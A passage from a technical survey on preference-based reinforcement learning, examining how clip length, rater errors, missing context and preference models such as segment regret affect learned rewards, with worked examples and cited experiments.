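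Their experiment on equal cuts divided 24-step episodes, with a maximum reward of 0.1 per step, into 1 to 24 clips. Regret under binary feedback again fell substantially as the number of clips rose. Flattening can explain only part of this, because the conditions were much milder than in the 2025 experiment. The factor exp(1.2/*m*) falls only from 3.3 to 1.05. Even a perfect episode has a return of 2.4, which earns a thumbs up 92% of the time, so whole-episode answers were still far from certain. Easier credit assignment and having more labels probably contributed too.

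### From single ratings to pairs

Both studies model feedback on one clip at a time, whereas raters in preference-based learning compare two. With feedback on a single clip, the curve flattens when that clip's sum is large, but in a comparison it flattens only when the difference between the two sums is large. For example, two 100-step clips that earn 0.50 and 0.48 per step are both practically certain to get a thumbs up when rated separately. Their sums differ by 2, so in a comparison the better one wins 88% of the time, which makes the label useful.

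Pairs with a large difference in reward can still produce uninformative labels. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyse comparisons between language models' answers and explain that earlier guarantees required a number of labels that grew exponentially with the range of the rewards. If a good answer and an excellent one are each compared with a poor one, both win nearly every time, so the labels barely distinguish them.

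Their remedy is to use more evenly matched opponents. The algorithm trains a model against a fixed opponent, then makes the improved model the new opponent, and repeats. Under their assumptions, the number of labels needed grows with the seventh power of the reward range instead of exponentially. They also ran a simpler test with an automated judge in place of people. When one answer in each pair came from the original model, the current model kept winning and its rewards hardly changed between the second and third rounds. The rewards changed more when both answers came from the current model.

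Pairing clips of similar quality is therefore another way to avoid the flat part of the curve, and it can keep comparisons informative even when the clips are long. With a running cheetah and one on its back, the choice may be obvious after only a few steps. Ratings and comparisons are also closely related mathematically. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts an algorithm for rewards given once per episode to comparisons of whole trajectories, with the same guarantee on the amount of data. It calls comparisons a weaker form of feedback because they reveal only the difference between two trajectories.

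The number of labels is a more serious obstacle to applying the results of Du and Liu. Both studies give feedback on every clip, so cutting episodes into shorter clips increases the number of labels. In the 2025 experiment, 30,000 episodes produced 30,000 labels with one clip per episode and 3 million with 100 clips per episode. At the 3 to 5 seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues recorded, a person would need 25 to 42 hours to give 30,000 labels and 2,500 to 4,200 hours to give 3 million.

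The experiments therefore hold the amount of behaviour constant rather than the number of answers. Assmus and colleagues do the same in their error bound for pairs, so longer clips mean fewer comparisons. If a rater can give only 700 answers, using them on 25-step clips in the steady-edge example gives 176 times as much information about the edge as using them on single steps. However, Du and colleagues' agents learned fastest when their episodes were cut into the shortest pieces.

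## How does clip length affect the reliability of labels?

The calculations so far assumed raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Real people also guess, overlook things and change their minds, and clip length probably affects how often they do so. Two very short clips may look alike, which leads to ties and guesses. Long clips show more, but they also give the rater more to remember and weigh up. Human data confirm that raters make more errors on similar clips, but provide much less evidence on whether length itself makes labels more or less reliable.

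### What counts as a reliable label

The reliability of a label can mean its *accuracy*, which is whether it agrees with the intended goal. If the task has a known reward function, researchers can check whether the rater chose the clip with the higher partial return. If not, they can compare the rater's answer with an expert's. Reliability can also mean *self-agreement*, which is how often a rater gives the same answer when shown the same pair again, or *agreement between raters*, which is how often different people choose the same clip.

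High self-agreement does not imply high accuracy. Suppose the cheetah should run without falling, but a rater thinks only speed matters. The rater may give the same answer every time and still be wrong whenever the faster cheetah falls. If all the raters misread the instructions this way, they will agree with one another too.

Mu and colleagues measured the accuracy of labels against a known reward, as did *CLARIFY*. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected labels from paid crowd workers and measured their accuracy against experts' answers. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) studied how people compare videos of a robot arm and measured raters' agreement with themselves. Agreement between raters has received the least attention. Christiano and colleagues suspected that contractors on the same training run were inconsistent with one another, but they gave no figure.

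### Similar clips and guesses

Mu and colleagues grouped pairs of 1.5-second clips by the difference in their true returns and collected 60 human labels for each group. The labels matched the true reward less often when the difference was smaller. The paper plots the match rates without listing them, and 60 labels give only a rough estimate of each. If the true rate were 80%, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points. *CLARIFY* found the same pattern in a similar experiment, where raters also judged more pairs to be clear as the difference in returns grew.

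Neither experiment varied clip length, so we can't conclude from them that longer clips produce fewer errors. Longer clips should help if raters respond to total reward, because a steady difference in quality adds up over time. But if raters respond to average reward per step, comparing the cheetahs' speeds rather than the distances covered, a longer clip helps only until the speeds are clear. The results don't distinguish these possibilities, because when all clips are equally long, the difference in total reward is proportional to the difference in average reward per step.

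The reliability of labels also depends on which pairs people compare. Many systems choose pairs on which several reward models disagree, as Christiano and colleagues did. Mu and colleagues show that, under simple assumptions, this favours pairs with similar returns, which people find hardest to judge. They also simulated a rater who answers at random when the returns of the two complete episodes differ by less than 30% of the recent average. Across four tasks, this rater could distinguish only 24% to 36% of the pairs chosen by disagreement, compared with 29% to 48% of those chosen by their own method.

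Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) add in *SENIOR* that clips in which the robot barely moves are hard to judge and may be labelled wrongly. Their method therefore selects pairs of clips that show visible movement in different directions. Adding this selection and a new way of exploring to an existing algorithm raised its average success rate on six simulated robot-arm tasks from 54% to 97%. The labels in those simulations came from an error-free program, so the improvement cannot be due to fewer labelling errors.

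Raters who see no difference can declare a tie, decline to answer or guess. A tie trains the reward model to predict similar partial returns for the two clips, and Christiano and colleagues note that ties are informative as long as they are not too common. Declining wastes the time spent on the pair but does no other harm. Guessing is worst, because the reward model is trained on the guess like any other choice.

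### How well human labels train agents

A less direct test of reliability is to train agents on human and synthetic labels and compare the results. In the 2017 robotics experiments, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except with the four-legged robot, where they were better. Christiano and colleagues had told raters to prefer clips in which that robot stood upright, which turned out to help it learn to walk.

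On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and they often only matched 40% fewer synthetic labels. The researchers suggested that the shortfall might come from mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and an uneven pace of work that concentrated labels on a few stages of training. Each result with human labels came from a single training run.

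A rough calculation gives the error rates that would explain these losses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a rater gives the wrong answer with probability *e* regardless of the clips, a label on two evenly matched clips keeps (1 − 2*e*)² of its information. An error rate of 15% would halve the information, and one of 11% would reduce it by 40%. The true error rates may have been lower, since the uneven pace of work could account for part of the loss.

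The 10% rate of random answers in the 2017 reward model was assumed, not measured. Random answers are right half the time, so a 10% rate produces a 5% error rate on obvious pairs. Because the assumed rate is the same for every clip length, it can account for a rater pressing the wrong key, but not for a rater being more likely to get confused by a very short clip or lose track of a long one.

This kind of confusion may have caused the clearest failure in the 2017 study. In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its cubes, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggested that short clips of the game can be confusing and hard to evaluate.

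Yuan and colleagues later got much better results than the 2017 study from Qbert clips of nearly the same length, 2 seconds instead of 1.7. With 2,000 crowd labels, their agent scored about 11,300 points, compared with 8,200 for synthetic labels and 11,000 for the true reward. They instructed their workers to play the game for at least ten minutes before labeling, whereas the 2017 contractors received only a one- or two-sentence description. Their agent also learned from recordings of a fairly competent player, while the 2017 agent had to discover good play for itself. Short clips alone therefore don't make Qbert unlearnable, but the two studies differ too much to show what improved the results.

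An agent's score is also a crude measure of label quality, because it depends on the learning algorithm as well as the labels. Yuan and colleagues used the same crowd labels with several algorithms and scored the agents on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert performance. On one two-legged walking task, agents trained with one algorithm scored 78 with crowd labels and 74 with synthetic labels. With another algorithm and the same type of reward model, the scores were 26 and 86 respectively.

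Human labels can also help because they differ from the true reward. In the driving game Enduro, the player earns points by overtaking other cars, which an agent rarely does by chance. The raters in the 2017 study tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and their agent did better than one trained on the game's score with a comparable algorithm. Some of those helpful labels would have counted as errors if checked strictly against the score.

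### What people miss in longer recordings

Lyu and colleagues asked people to compare complete episodes in which a robot arm picked up a can and put it in a bin. They first interviewed 12 people who had each compared 36 pairs. Some had overlooked details, such as a light collision between the can and the table. Others changed their criteria as they worked. One participant at first treated a knocked-over can as a serious failure, but gave collisions less weight after seeing that the robot could still pick it up. Several found the work tiring, and one called it "incredibly tedious".

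The researchers then had 42 people label 105 pairs each, plus 10 repeats to measure their consistency. The episodes lasted up to about 8 seconds. With an ordinary side-by-side display, people repeated their earlier answer 79% of the time. A second group used an interface that marked key moments, showed how unusual each movement was, introduced varied pairs early and suggested breaks. They repeated their earlier answer 89% of the time, but took about 16 seconds per pair instead of 12. The two groups reported similar confidence, so confidence was a poor guide to consistency.

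Ignoring ties, raters would agree with themselves 79% of the time if they made independent errors on 12% of their answers, or if they always gave the same answer on 58% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 42%. In the first case, asking each question several times and taking the majority answer would remove most of the errors. In the second, it would mainly show that the raters had no settled preference on many of the pairs.

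The problems that Lyu and colleagues describe could plausibly result from long recordings, which give labellers more to miss and more to weigh. But nobody in the study labelled short clips of the same task. Some of the problems would probably affect short clips too, since fatigue and changing criteria build up over a whole session, not just within a single video.

Yuan and colleagues wrote rules to try to prevent disagreements about how to weigh good moments against bad ones. Their clips lasted 2 to 4 seconds, long enough for a robot to run well and then stumble. Under the rules for a walking robot, one that is about to fall is worse than one walking normally, even if it has travelled further. If both walk normally, the one that travels further is better. If both walk abnormally or nearly fall, the one that keeps a normal posture for longer or travels further is better.

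Rules like these make answers easier to predict, but they don't fit the assumption that raters add up rewards. Enough extra distance would outweigh a stumble in a sum, but no amount would under the rule. Longer clips make such conflicts more likely because they are more likely to contain both good and bad behaviour.

To test the labelling procedure, Yuan and colleagues had experts label clips of a simulated car turning left. Crowd workers labelled clips of the same task under three conditions: with a written description alone, with five worked examples added, and with a filter added as well. Accuracy improved with each addition and reached 98% with the filter. The clips lasted about 3.3 seconds, so people can be very accurate on clips twice as long as those used in 2017.

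But this was a favourable case. The 98% covers only the labels that remained after the filter discarded work that fell below a required accuracy on a set of expert-labelled pairs. The rules were also unusually concrete. Reaching the finish and avoiding collisions came first, and average speed came second.

### Simulated raters with human flaws

Testing algorithms with many kinds of unreliable people would be slow and expensive. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, therefore wrote a program that imitates flawed raters. Its basic version always chooses the clip with the higher partial return, and the researchers changed one thing at a time:

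- The *mistake* rater gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- The *stochastic* rater chooses at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, so it errs most often on close pairs.
- The *skip* rater declines to answer if neither clip earns much reward.
- The *equal* rater declares a tie if the partial returns are close.
- The *myopic* rater gives more weight to steps near the end of the clip.

The mistake rater flips 10% of its answers rather than randomising them, so on obvious pairs it is wrong twice as often as the 2017 model assumed. Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method over ten runs. Both learned fairly efficiently from the perfect, skip and equal raters but often did poorly with the mistake and stochastic raters. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, the skip and equal raters even worked better than the perfect rater. One likely reason is that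 forcing a choice between two nearly equal clips pushes their predicted rewards apart without good cause.

Later work has reused these raters, including *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy labels. They are useful for comparing algorithms, but their rules contain assumptions about clip length. Lee and colleagues set the threshold for ties at

$$\frac{H}{T}\,R_{\text{avg}} \times 0.1,$$

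where *H* is the clip length, *T* is the episode length and *R*avg is the agent's current average return. If the agent earns 0.5 per step on average, the rater declares a tie whenever the partial returns differ by less than 0.05 per step of clip length.

Because the tie threshold grows in proportion to clip length, length makes no difference when one clip has the same edge at every step. An edge of 0.04 per step always produces a tie, and an edge of 0.1 never does. If each step instead favours one clip or the other by 0.1 at random, the typical total difference grows only with the square root of length. It is 0.5 for 25-step clips, where the threshold is 1.25, and 1 for 100-step clips, where the threshold is 5. The simulated rater therefore declares more ties on long clips, whereas people would be expected to declare more ties on short clips if they struggle to see differences in them.

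The random-answer rule of Mu and colleagues depends on the returns of whole episodes, so the error rate for a given pair of episodes is the same whether the rater sees one second or ten. Neither this rule nor the previous one can show how clip length affects human errors.

### Why myopia matters more in long clips

Lee and colleagues introduced the myopic rater because people may remember the end of a clip best. This rater multiplies the reward at each step by 0.9 for every step remaining in the clip. By contrast, Christiano and colleagues used a formula that assumes raters are indifferent to when something happens within a clip, but considered discounting a reasonable alternative.

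The table shows the effect of a factor of 0.9 at different clip lengths. The last two columns give the probability that a Bradley–Terry rater chooses the better clip, again with a steady edge of 0.1 per step.

| Clip length (steps) | Weight of first step compared with last | Share of weight on last 10 steps | Better clip wins, equal weights | Better clip wins, myopic rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
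| 10 | 0.39 | 100% | 0.731 | 0.657 |
| 25 | 0.08 | 70% | 0.924 | 0.717 |
| 50 | 0.006 | 65% | 0.993 | 0.730 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 65% | 0.99995 | 0.731 |

The weights never add up to more than 10, however long the clip is. A 100-step clip therefore gives this rater about as much information as a 10-step clip gives a rater who weights all steps equally. Lengthening the clip beyond 25 steps barely improves the rater's answers.

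Myopia can also reverse a choice. Suppose one cheetah earns 1 per step for the first 80% of a clip, then falls and earns nothing, while another earns 0.5 per step throughout. The first has the higher partial return at any clip length. The myopic rater's weighted totals for the first and second cheetahs are 4.6 and 3.3 with 10-step clips, and 5.2 and 4.6 with 25-step clips, so the rater chooses correctly at both lengths. With 50-step clips, the totals are 3.4 and 5.0, and the rater picks the wrong clip.

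A reward model that weights all steps equally adds to the problem. In a 100-step clip, the first 90 steps have only 35% of the influence on the myopic rater's choice, but the model gives them 90% of the credit or blame.

These numbers depend on the factor of 0.9, which Lee and colleagues chose without measuring it in people. With this factor, a step's weight halves about every 6.6 steps. In the clips of Mu and colleagues, where 50 steps last 1.5 seconds, this takes 0.2 seconds. A person who has just watched a cheetah fall probably remembers it for longer than that. Human memory also depends on time rather than simulator steps, so a realistic model would need a different factor for each frame rate.

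### An experiment that varies only length

None of the human studies described here varied clip length while keeping everything else the same. Christiano and colleagues came closest when they asked people to compare clips of different lengths, but they reported their impressions rather than error rates. Comparing figures across studies does not help either, because the 98% for driving clips and the 79% for robot-arm episodes measure different kinds of reliability, on different tasks and with different instructions.

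To test the effect of clip length, researchers could start with pairs of recorded episodes from tasks with known rewards. They would cut clips of, say, 0.5, 1.5, 5 and 15 seconds around the same moments and randomly assign each rater to one length. All raters would get the same instructions, playback speed and answer options, including "tie" and "can't tell". Several people would label every pair, and each rater would see some pairs twice, far apart and with left and right swapped. Researchers could then measure how accurate the labels are and how often raters agree with themselves and with each other.

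The experiment would need two sets of clip pairs. In the first, researchers would cut each pair from the same two episodes at every length, to measure the overall effect of longer clips. In the second, they would keep the difference in partial return the same at every length. If errors still increased with length, the likely cause would be how labelers remember or weigh events, rather than the size of the difference. Placing the same stumble early in some clips and late in others would test directly for myopia.

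Sixty labels per clip length would be too few to detect a fall in accuracy from 85% to 80%. By the usual statistical standards, that would take about 900 labels per length, and more in practice because answers from the same rater are not independent. Labeling 900 short clips at 4 seconds each would take about an hour, so most of the time and effort would go into labeling the longer clips and recruiting enough raters.

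## What do raters lose when they see only a clip?

A clip doesn't show even a careful rater how the agent got into its situation or what happens after the last frame, and it may give little idea of how hard the situation was. Suppose a clip shows the cheetah staggering at low speed. It may have just tripped over its own feet, or it may be recovering well from a fall. In the next second it may regain its stride or land on its back. A rater who knew what came before and after might choose differently between the same two clips.

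### The 2017 instructions

Christiano and colleagues dealt with the missing context mainly by telling raters to disregard it. Their instructions asked for the clip "in which better things happen" and told raters to judge only what they saw in it. Atari raters also had to ignore how the agent got into its situation, so an agent earned no credit for having more lives left or being on a more advanced level. They were to treat a clip as average play if the agent was already dead when it started, and as definitely bad if it might contain even one frame of the agent dying.

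These rules fit a reward model that adds up rewards inside the clip. If an agent lost a life before the clip began, the loss should count against another clip that shows it. If the agent is likely to do badly after the clip ends, the reinforcement learning algorithm should account for this by adding up the rewards of later steps, so the rater does not need to predict it.

Raters still needed to know what good play looks like. The Atari contractors were instructed to play the game for five minutes before rating clips, because it is often hard to tell from short clips what a game is about. They therefore had more preparation than the paper's main text suggests, and differed less from Yuan and colleagues' Qbert workers.

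The robotics instructions included short rules for each robot but no practice session. In the pendulum task, the pendulum could move off the side of the screen, so one rule was to prefer a visible pendulum that hadn't fallen to one that was out of view.

### A crash just after the last frame

Knox and colleagues use two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall to show what can go wrong. In the first, the car starts in a safe position and speeds towards the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a crash is likely from the start, but the car escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it ends before any penalty, while the second includes a penalty for touching the wall. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would still prefer the second clip, although they did not test this pair on raters.

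Suppose a scrape reduces reward by 2 units and a crash by 10. The partial returns are 0 for the speeding car and −2 for the escaping one, so the usual preference model predicts that a rater will choose the speeding car with probability 0.88. A rater who followed the 2017 instructions exactly would also choose it, because the scrape is the only bad event shown. If the clips ran slightly longer and showed the crash, the speeding car's partial return would drop to −10, and the predicted probability of choosing the escaping car would be 0.9997.

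### Segment regret

Knox and colleagues propose that raters judge the quality of the decisions in a clip. They measure this by *segment regret*, which is how far those decisions fall short of the best possible ones. (It is not the same as the cumulative regret of a learning algorithm.) The definition relies on the *state value* V*(s), the return that the best policy would expect from state *s* onward. In a deterministic task, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, the regret of a clip with *L* steps is

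$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} r_t + V^*(s_L)\Big).$$

The first term is the best return available from the start of the clip. The bracket is the reward the agent collected during the clip plus the best return still available when it ends. The two are equal if every decision was optimal, and each suboptimal decision makes the bracket smaller. The values of the states in the middle of the clip cancel when the losses at each step are added, so they do not appear.

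In the car example, the speeding car starts with a value of 0, collects a reward of 0 and ends with a value of −10, assuming it can no longer avoid the crash. Its regret is 0 − (0 − 10) = 10. The escaping car starts with a value of −2, assuming a scrape is the best possible outcome. It collects a reward of −2 and ends with a value of 0, so its regret is 0. The regret preference model keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces each clip's partial return with its negative regret. It predicts a probability of 0.99995 that a rater will choose the escape.

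A small grid shows the role of the starting point. Suppose, following another of Knox and colleagues' examples, that an agent has to reach a goal and loses 1 unit of reward at every step until it arrives. The value of a state is then minus its distance from the goal. The table compares three two-step clips.

| Clip | Distance to goal, start to end | Partial return | Value at start | Value at end | Segment regret |
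|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 to 3 | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| B | 5 to 7 | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |
| C | 10 to 8 | −2 | −10 | −8 | 0 |

The partial return model gives these clips the same score. Under the regret model, a rater prefers either A or C to B with probability 0.98. Clip B's two wasted steps add 4 units of regret because the agent also has to walk back.

Suppose a rater considers the future but forgets that C started further away. Adding the partial return to the end value gives −9 for B and −10 for C, so this rater chooses B with probability 0.73, even though the agent in B walked the wrong way. Subtracting each clip's start value corrects for B's closer start.

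Slightly longer clips would not help the partial return model here. Two agents that start 5 steps from the goal lose 1 unit per step whichever way they walk, so their partial returns stay equal for the first 5 steps. Their returns differ only in clips of 6 steps or more, when one agent has reached the goal and the other is still losing reward. Knox and colleagues list chess, Go and soccer among the tasks where the reward stays constant until the end.

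In a deterministic task, the two preference models agree if both recordings start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, because the start values are equal and the end values are zero. Wilson and colleagues used pairs that shared a starting state, so neither clip had a harder start, but raters still couldn't see what happened after the clips ended.

A clip can also hide the role of luck because it shows only one of the results that an action might have had. Buying a lottery ticket looks wise in a clip where the ticket wins. For tasks with chance events, Knox and colleagues compare the expected result of each action with that of the best action available, so a bad bet counts as a mistake even if it wins. They suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and on how researchers ask the question.

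### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on human choices. The task was to drive a delivery van across a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination added 50 units, hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and either one ended the episode. Each move subtracted 1 unit on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Some squares also held a coin that added 1 unit or a roadblock that subtracted 1.

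The subjects were recruited through the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk and first learned the rules from written instructions and practice games, with rewards expressed as dollars. They finished the training by driving two episodes on the map used for the comparisons. Each subject then judged 40 to 50 pairs of 3-step clips. Of 143 subjects, 58 failed a test of the rules, and another 35 at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The researchers removed both groups, which left 50 subjects and 1,812 preferences over 1,245 different pairs.

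To separate the influence of state values from that of partial return, Knox and colleagues looked at pairs with the same difference in partial return. Changes in state value still affected choices, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3 in both groups that had enough data for the test.

They then measured how well each model predicted choices that it had not been fitted to. The measure was cross-entropy loss, where lower is better:

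| Preference model | Loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Segment regret | 0.57 | 56% |

The last column converts each loss into an average probability (a geometric mean). The regret model predicted the choices better, but both models left most of the uncertainty unexplained. Adding Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people sometimes answer at random improved neither model.

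A more flexible model, with a loss of 0.55, gives separate weights to the start value, the partial return and the end value. When the weight on partial return is scaled to 1, the end value has a weight of 0.94 and the start value −0.53. Exact segment regret would require weights of 1 and −1. The subjects therefore weighed the best possible future after the clip almost as heavily as the events in it, but they adjusted for a hard start only about half as much as segment regret requires.

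With these weights, clips A, B and C in the grid example score −2.2, −5.9 and −4.2. Clip B, in which the agent walked the wrong way, still scores lowest. But C scores lower than A even though both agents moved perfectly, because the agent in C started further from the goal.

The experiment probably exaggerates the regret model's advantage on ordinary pairs, because the researchers deliberately chose many pairs on which the two models disagreed. The subjects also knew the rewards and had driven on the same map, so they could often tell whether a van was heading the right way. The researchers made the best route hard to work out from most squares, but a contractor watching an unfamiliar robot would have much less information. Since every clip had three steps, the results do not show whether people give less weight to the future when they see more of the episode.

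### AI judges with and without the rest of the run

One way to measure the effect of missing context is to show a judge the same behaviour with and without context. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) reports a test of this kind. The judges were AI models, so the results concern models, not people.

The judges assessed recorded runs of an agent doing household chores, such as putting a heated mug in a cabinet, in a text-based simulation. A judge scored each action from 0 to 1 on whether it had contributed usefully to the goal. At first the judge saw the run only up to that action, without its result. The researchers then added the immediate result, then 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the rest of the run. They ranked the actions in each run by score and measured how far the ranks moved from the original order.

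The main results come from JEV, a model that answers questions with choices or scores instead of text. Across 167 runs and 2,849 actions, seeing the immediate result moved an action's rank by 1.95 positions on average, and seeing the full run moved it by 3.30. The runs averaged about 17 actions, and shuffling the ranks at random would move an action by about 5.7 positions, so a shift of 3.30 is substantial.

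In one run, the agent put a cold mug in the cabinet, took it out, heated it and put it back. Given only the earlier steps, JEV scored the premature placement at 0.79 and opening the microwave at 0.20. Given the full run, it lowered the placement's score to 0.60 and raised the microwave step's to 0.76. Adding only the immediate results to the earlier steps, however, made the judgement worse, with the placement scored at 0.90 and opening the microwave at 0.18.

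A ranking can change without improving, so stronger evidence comes from training a small language model on JEV's scores. The model completed 78.3% of the household tasks when JEV had judged each action from the run so far, and 82.9% when JEV had seen the full run. The benefit depended on what JEV was asked. When the researchers asked it how likely the task was to succeed after each action, seeing the full run lowered the trained model's success rate from 79.0% to 69.3%. Once JEV could see the ending, it gave similar scores to useful and useless actions in the same run.

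The experiment tests only the effect of hiding what came after an action, because the judges always saw everything that came before it. A short clip would also hide most of that history. The judges also scored single actions in runs of at most 30 steps, whereas raters in preference-based learning compare clips.

### Do raters judge imagined futures?

If people fill in missing context themselves, their labels may describe events that never happened. Bewley and Lecue (2022) warn in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* that a person may judge the actions they expect next, or an outcome the agent nearly reached, when the method assumes they are judging the recording itself. In their study, they looped the videos so that people could review every part, but looping a video cannot show what happens after it ends.

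The delivery experiment supports the objection, since its subjects gave the end value a weight of 0.94. The 2017 raters' praise for near-overtakes in Enduro is slight evidence for it too.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) gives weaker evidence that raters do more than add up rewards. Five volunteers compared clips of robots, with each clip's total reward shown above it to help with close calls. In one kind of comparison, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total because the higher-scoring behaviour looked clumsy or indirect. The paper doesn't report how many such choices they made, and raters could dislike clumsy movement without predicting anything.

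Looking ahead can be useful, because a rater who rejects the speeding car gives a warning that the rewards inside the clip do not contain. But a reward model based on partial return is trained as if the rater had judged only the steps on the screen. Training therefore lowers the reward for approaching the wall, and another clip may lower the reward for the crash itself, so the agent is penalized twice. The extra penalty can speed up learning, as the raters' early praise seems to have done in Enduro, but it can also make the agent avoid safe driving near walls.

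Raters can also mispredict what happens after a clip ends. Segment regret assumes that the rater imagines the best possible continuation. If the speeding car could still brake in time, the clip's end value and regret would both be 0. But a rater who has seen this agent crash repeatedly may expect another crash and reject the clip. The label then reflects the rater's beliefs about the agent as well as their goals. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) addresses how to separate the two.

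Bewley and Lecue note, however, that methods that ignore anticipated behaviour have had positive results. This is reassuring for tasks like running, where a cheetah that is moving fast and steadily will probably still be doing so a second later. Raters who judge the clip and raters who judge what they expect to happen next would then mostly prefer the same clip. It is less reassuring for tasks with a distant goal, where every clip from before the agent reaches the goal can have the same partial return.

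Instructions may reduce the problem but probably won't remove it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested whether changing only the question people were asked would make their choices follow partial return or regret more closely. Changing the question helped with both, but the effect was statistically significant only for some models in some settings. Christiano and colleagues did not report whether their contractors managed to judge only what they saw.

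Longer clips show raters more of what they would otherwise have to predict. But unless a clip runs to the end of the episode, it still leaves out what happens after its last frame. How much this matters depends on how much state values vary from one clip to another. A second or two may be enough to compare two cheetahs running steadily at the same speed, because their state values differ little. But if one car is about to hit a wall and another has just avoided one, their state values differ greatly, and an extra second can reverse the rater's choice.

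## Can a better model of the rater make up for missing context?

A preference model can recover missing context only if the rater took that context into account. Clips A and B from the grid task both start 5 steps from the goal and have a partial return of −2. In clip A the agent walks two steps towards the goal, and in clip B it walks two steps away. The table shows what five models predict for this pair when they use the task's true rewards.

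| Preference model | Assumption about what the rater considers | Probability of choosing clip A |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Rewards inside the clip | 0.50 |
| Segment regret | How each decision compares with the best one | 0.98 |
| Bootstrapped return | Rewards inside the clip and the future the rater expects | 0.98 if the rater's beliefs are correct |
| Hindsight | Each step in light of the steps that follow it in the clip | 0.50 |
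| History-dependent | Each step in light of earlier ones, with more weight on decisive moments | 0.50 |

The hindsight and history-dependent models don't help here because they use only what happens inside the clip. In practice, however, a reward model doesn't have access to the true rewards, so it learns whatever rewards best explain the labels. These can favour clip A even under the partial return model.

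### Advantage mistaken for reward

Suppose raters choose clip A 98% of the time, as the regret model predicts. A reward model based on partial return can fit this rate by giving 0 to each step towards the goal and −2 to each step away, because the clips' summed rewards then differ by 4. But the true reward is −1 for every step in either direction.

The fitted numbers are *advantages*. The advantage of an action is the return expected from taking it and acting optimally afterwards, minus the state value. It is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. A step away from the goal has a reward of −1 and lengthens the remaining walk by one step, so its advantage is −2. The sum of the advantages in a clip is the negative of its segment regret.

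Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that this happens in general. If raters judge by regret, a program that assumes partial return learns an approximation of the advantage and then uses it as a reward.

With exact advantages, the mistake doesn't change which policies are optimal. The highest reward available in every state is 0, so the best possible return from every state is also 0. An agent can achieve that return only by choosing, at every step, an action that is optimal under the true reward.

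Learning even becomes easier, because a wrong turn lowers the reward immediately instead of delaying the agent's arrival. Knox and colleagues tested this on 100 small grid tasks, using advantages fitted to 100,000 synthetic labels. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from these advantages than from the true reward. Choosing the action with the highest learned advantage worked better still and needed no reinforcement learning. Knox and colleagues suggest this may be why the partial return model works well in practice despite describing people poorly.

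The main danger is that labels on clips of equal length do not determine the reward's zero point. Adding 1.5 to the reward for every step in the example makes it 1.5 for a step towards the goal and −0.5 for a step away. The agent now gains 1 unit each time it steps forward and back. Without discounting or a time limit, it gets more reward by repeating this than by reaching the goal. Subtracting a constant instead can make an agent end an episode that it should continue.

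Knox and colleagues reduce this error by letting clips run past the end of an episode into extra steps where nothing happens and the reward is 0. In 30 grid tasks with 3-step clips, this greatly improved agents that used the learned function as a reward. It did not remove the bias completely, and it made little difference to agents that chose the action with the highest learned advantage.

The labels in these tests came from a program that judges by regret, but the people in the delivery experiment corrected for a hard start only about half as much as the regret model requires. A function fitted to their choices would therefore probably mix advantage with extra credit for being near the goal.

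### Learning the policy without a reward

If labels show which decisions are good, a program can use them to train the policy directly. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, do this with a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the agent for keeping some randomness in its actions. In this setting, the advantage of an action depends only on how likely the best policy is to choose it:

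$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

Here π*(a | s) is that probability, and α sets how much the randomness is worth. The Bradley–Terry model can therefore score a clip by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that the policy gives to the clip's actions. Leaving out discounting, the predicted probability of choosing clip A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\left(\sum_A \log \pi(a \mid s)\, -\, \sum_B \log \pi(a \mid s)\right)}}.$$

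With α = 1, the predicted probability that the rater prefers clip A is 0.50 for a policy that walks in either direction with equal probability, and 0.99 for one that steps towards the goal 90% of the time. A label in favour of clip A therefore trains the policy to walk towards the goal. The zero point is no longer arbitrary, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1.

Hejna and colleagues tested the contrastive method on six simulated robot-arm tasks with 64-step clips. They generated the labels by estimating regret with an expert policy, so the labels matched the method's assumption. With one label for every two clips, it beat a method that learns a reward first on five of the six tasks when both used exact measurements of the robot's state. With camera images, the two performed about equally on most tasks, but the contrastive method trained 1.6 times as fast.

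Results with human labels were mixed. Contrastive preference learning scored 109 on one hopping-robot dataset, compared with 89 for the reward-based method, but it scored 48 against 72 on one walking-robot dataset. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the walking labels may not follow regret, because one person provided them using rules planned in advance. Each dataset had only 100 or 500 labels, so the researchers first trained a separate model to predict choices between whole clips and used it to generate more labels. Contrastive preference learning also needs a lot of memory for long clips.

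### What if raters don't know the best policy?

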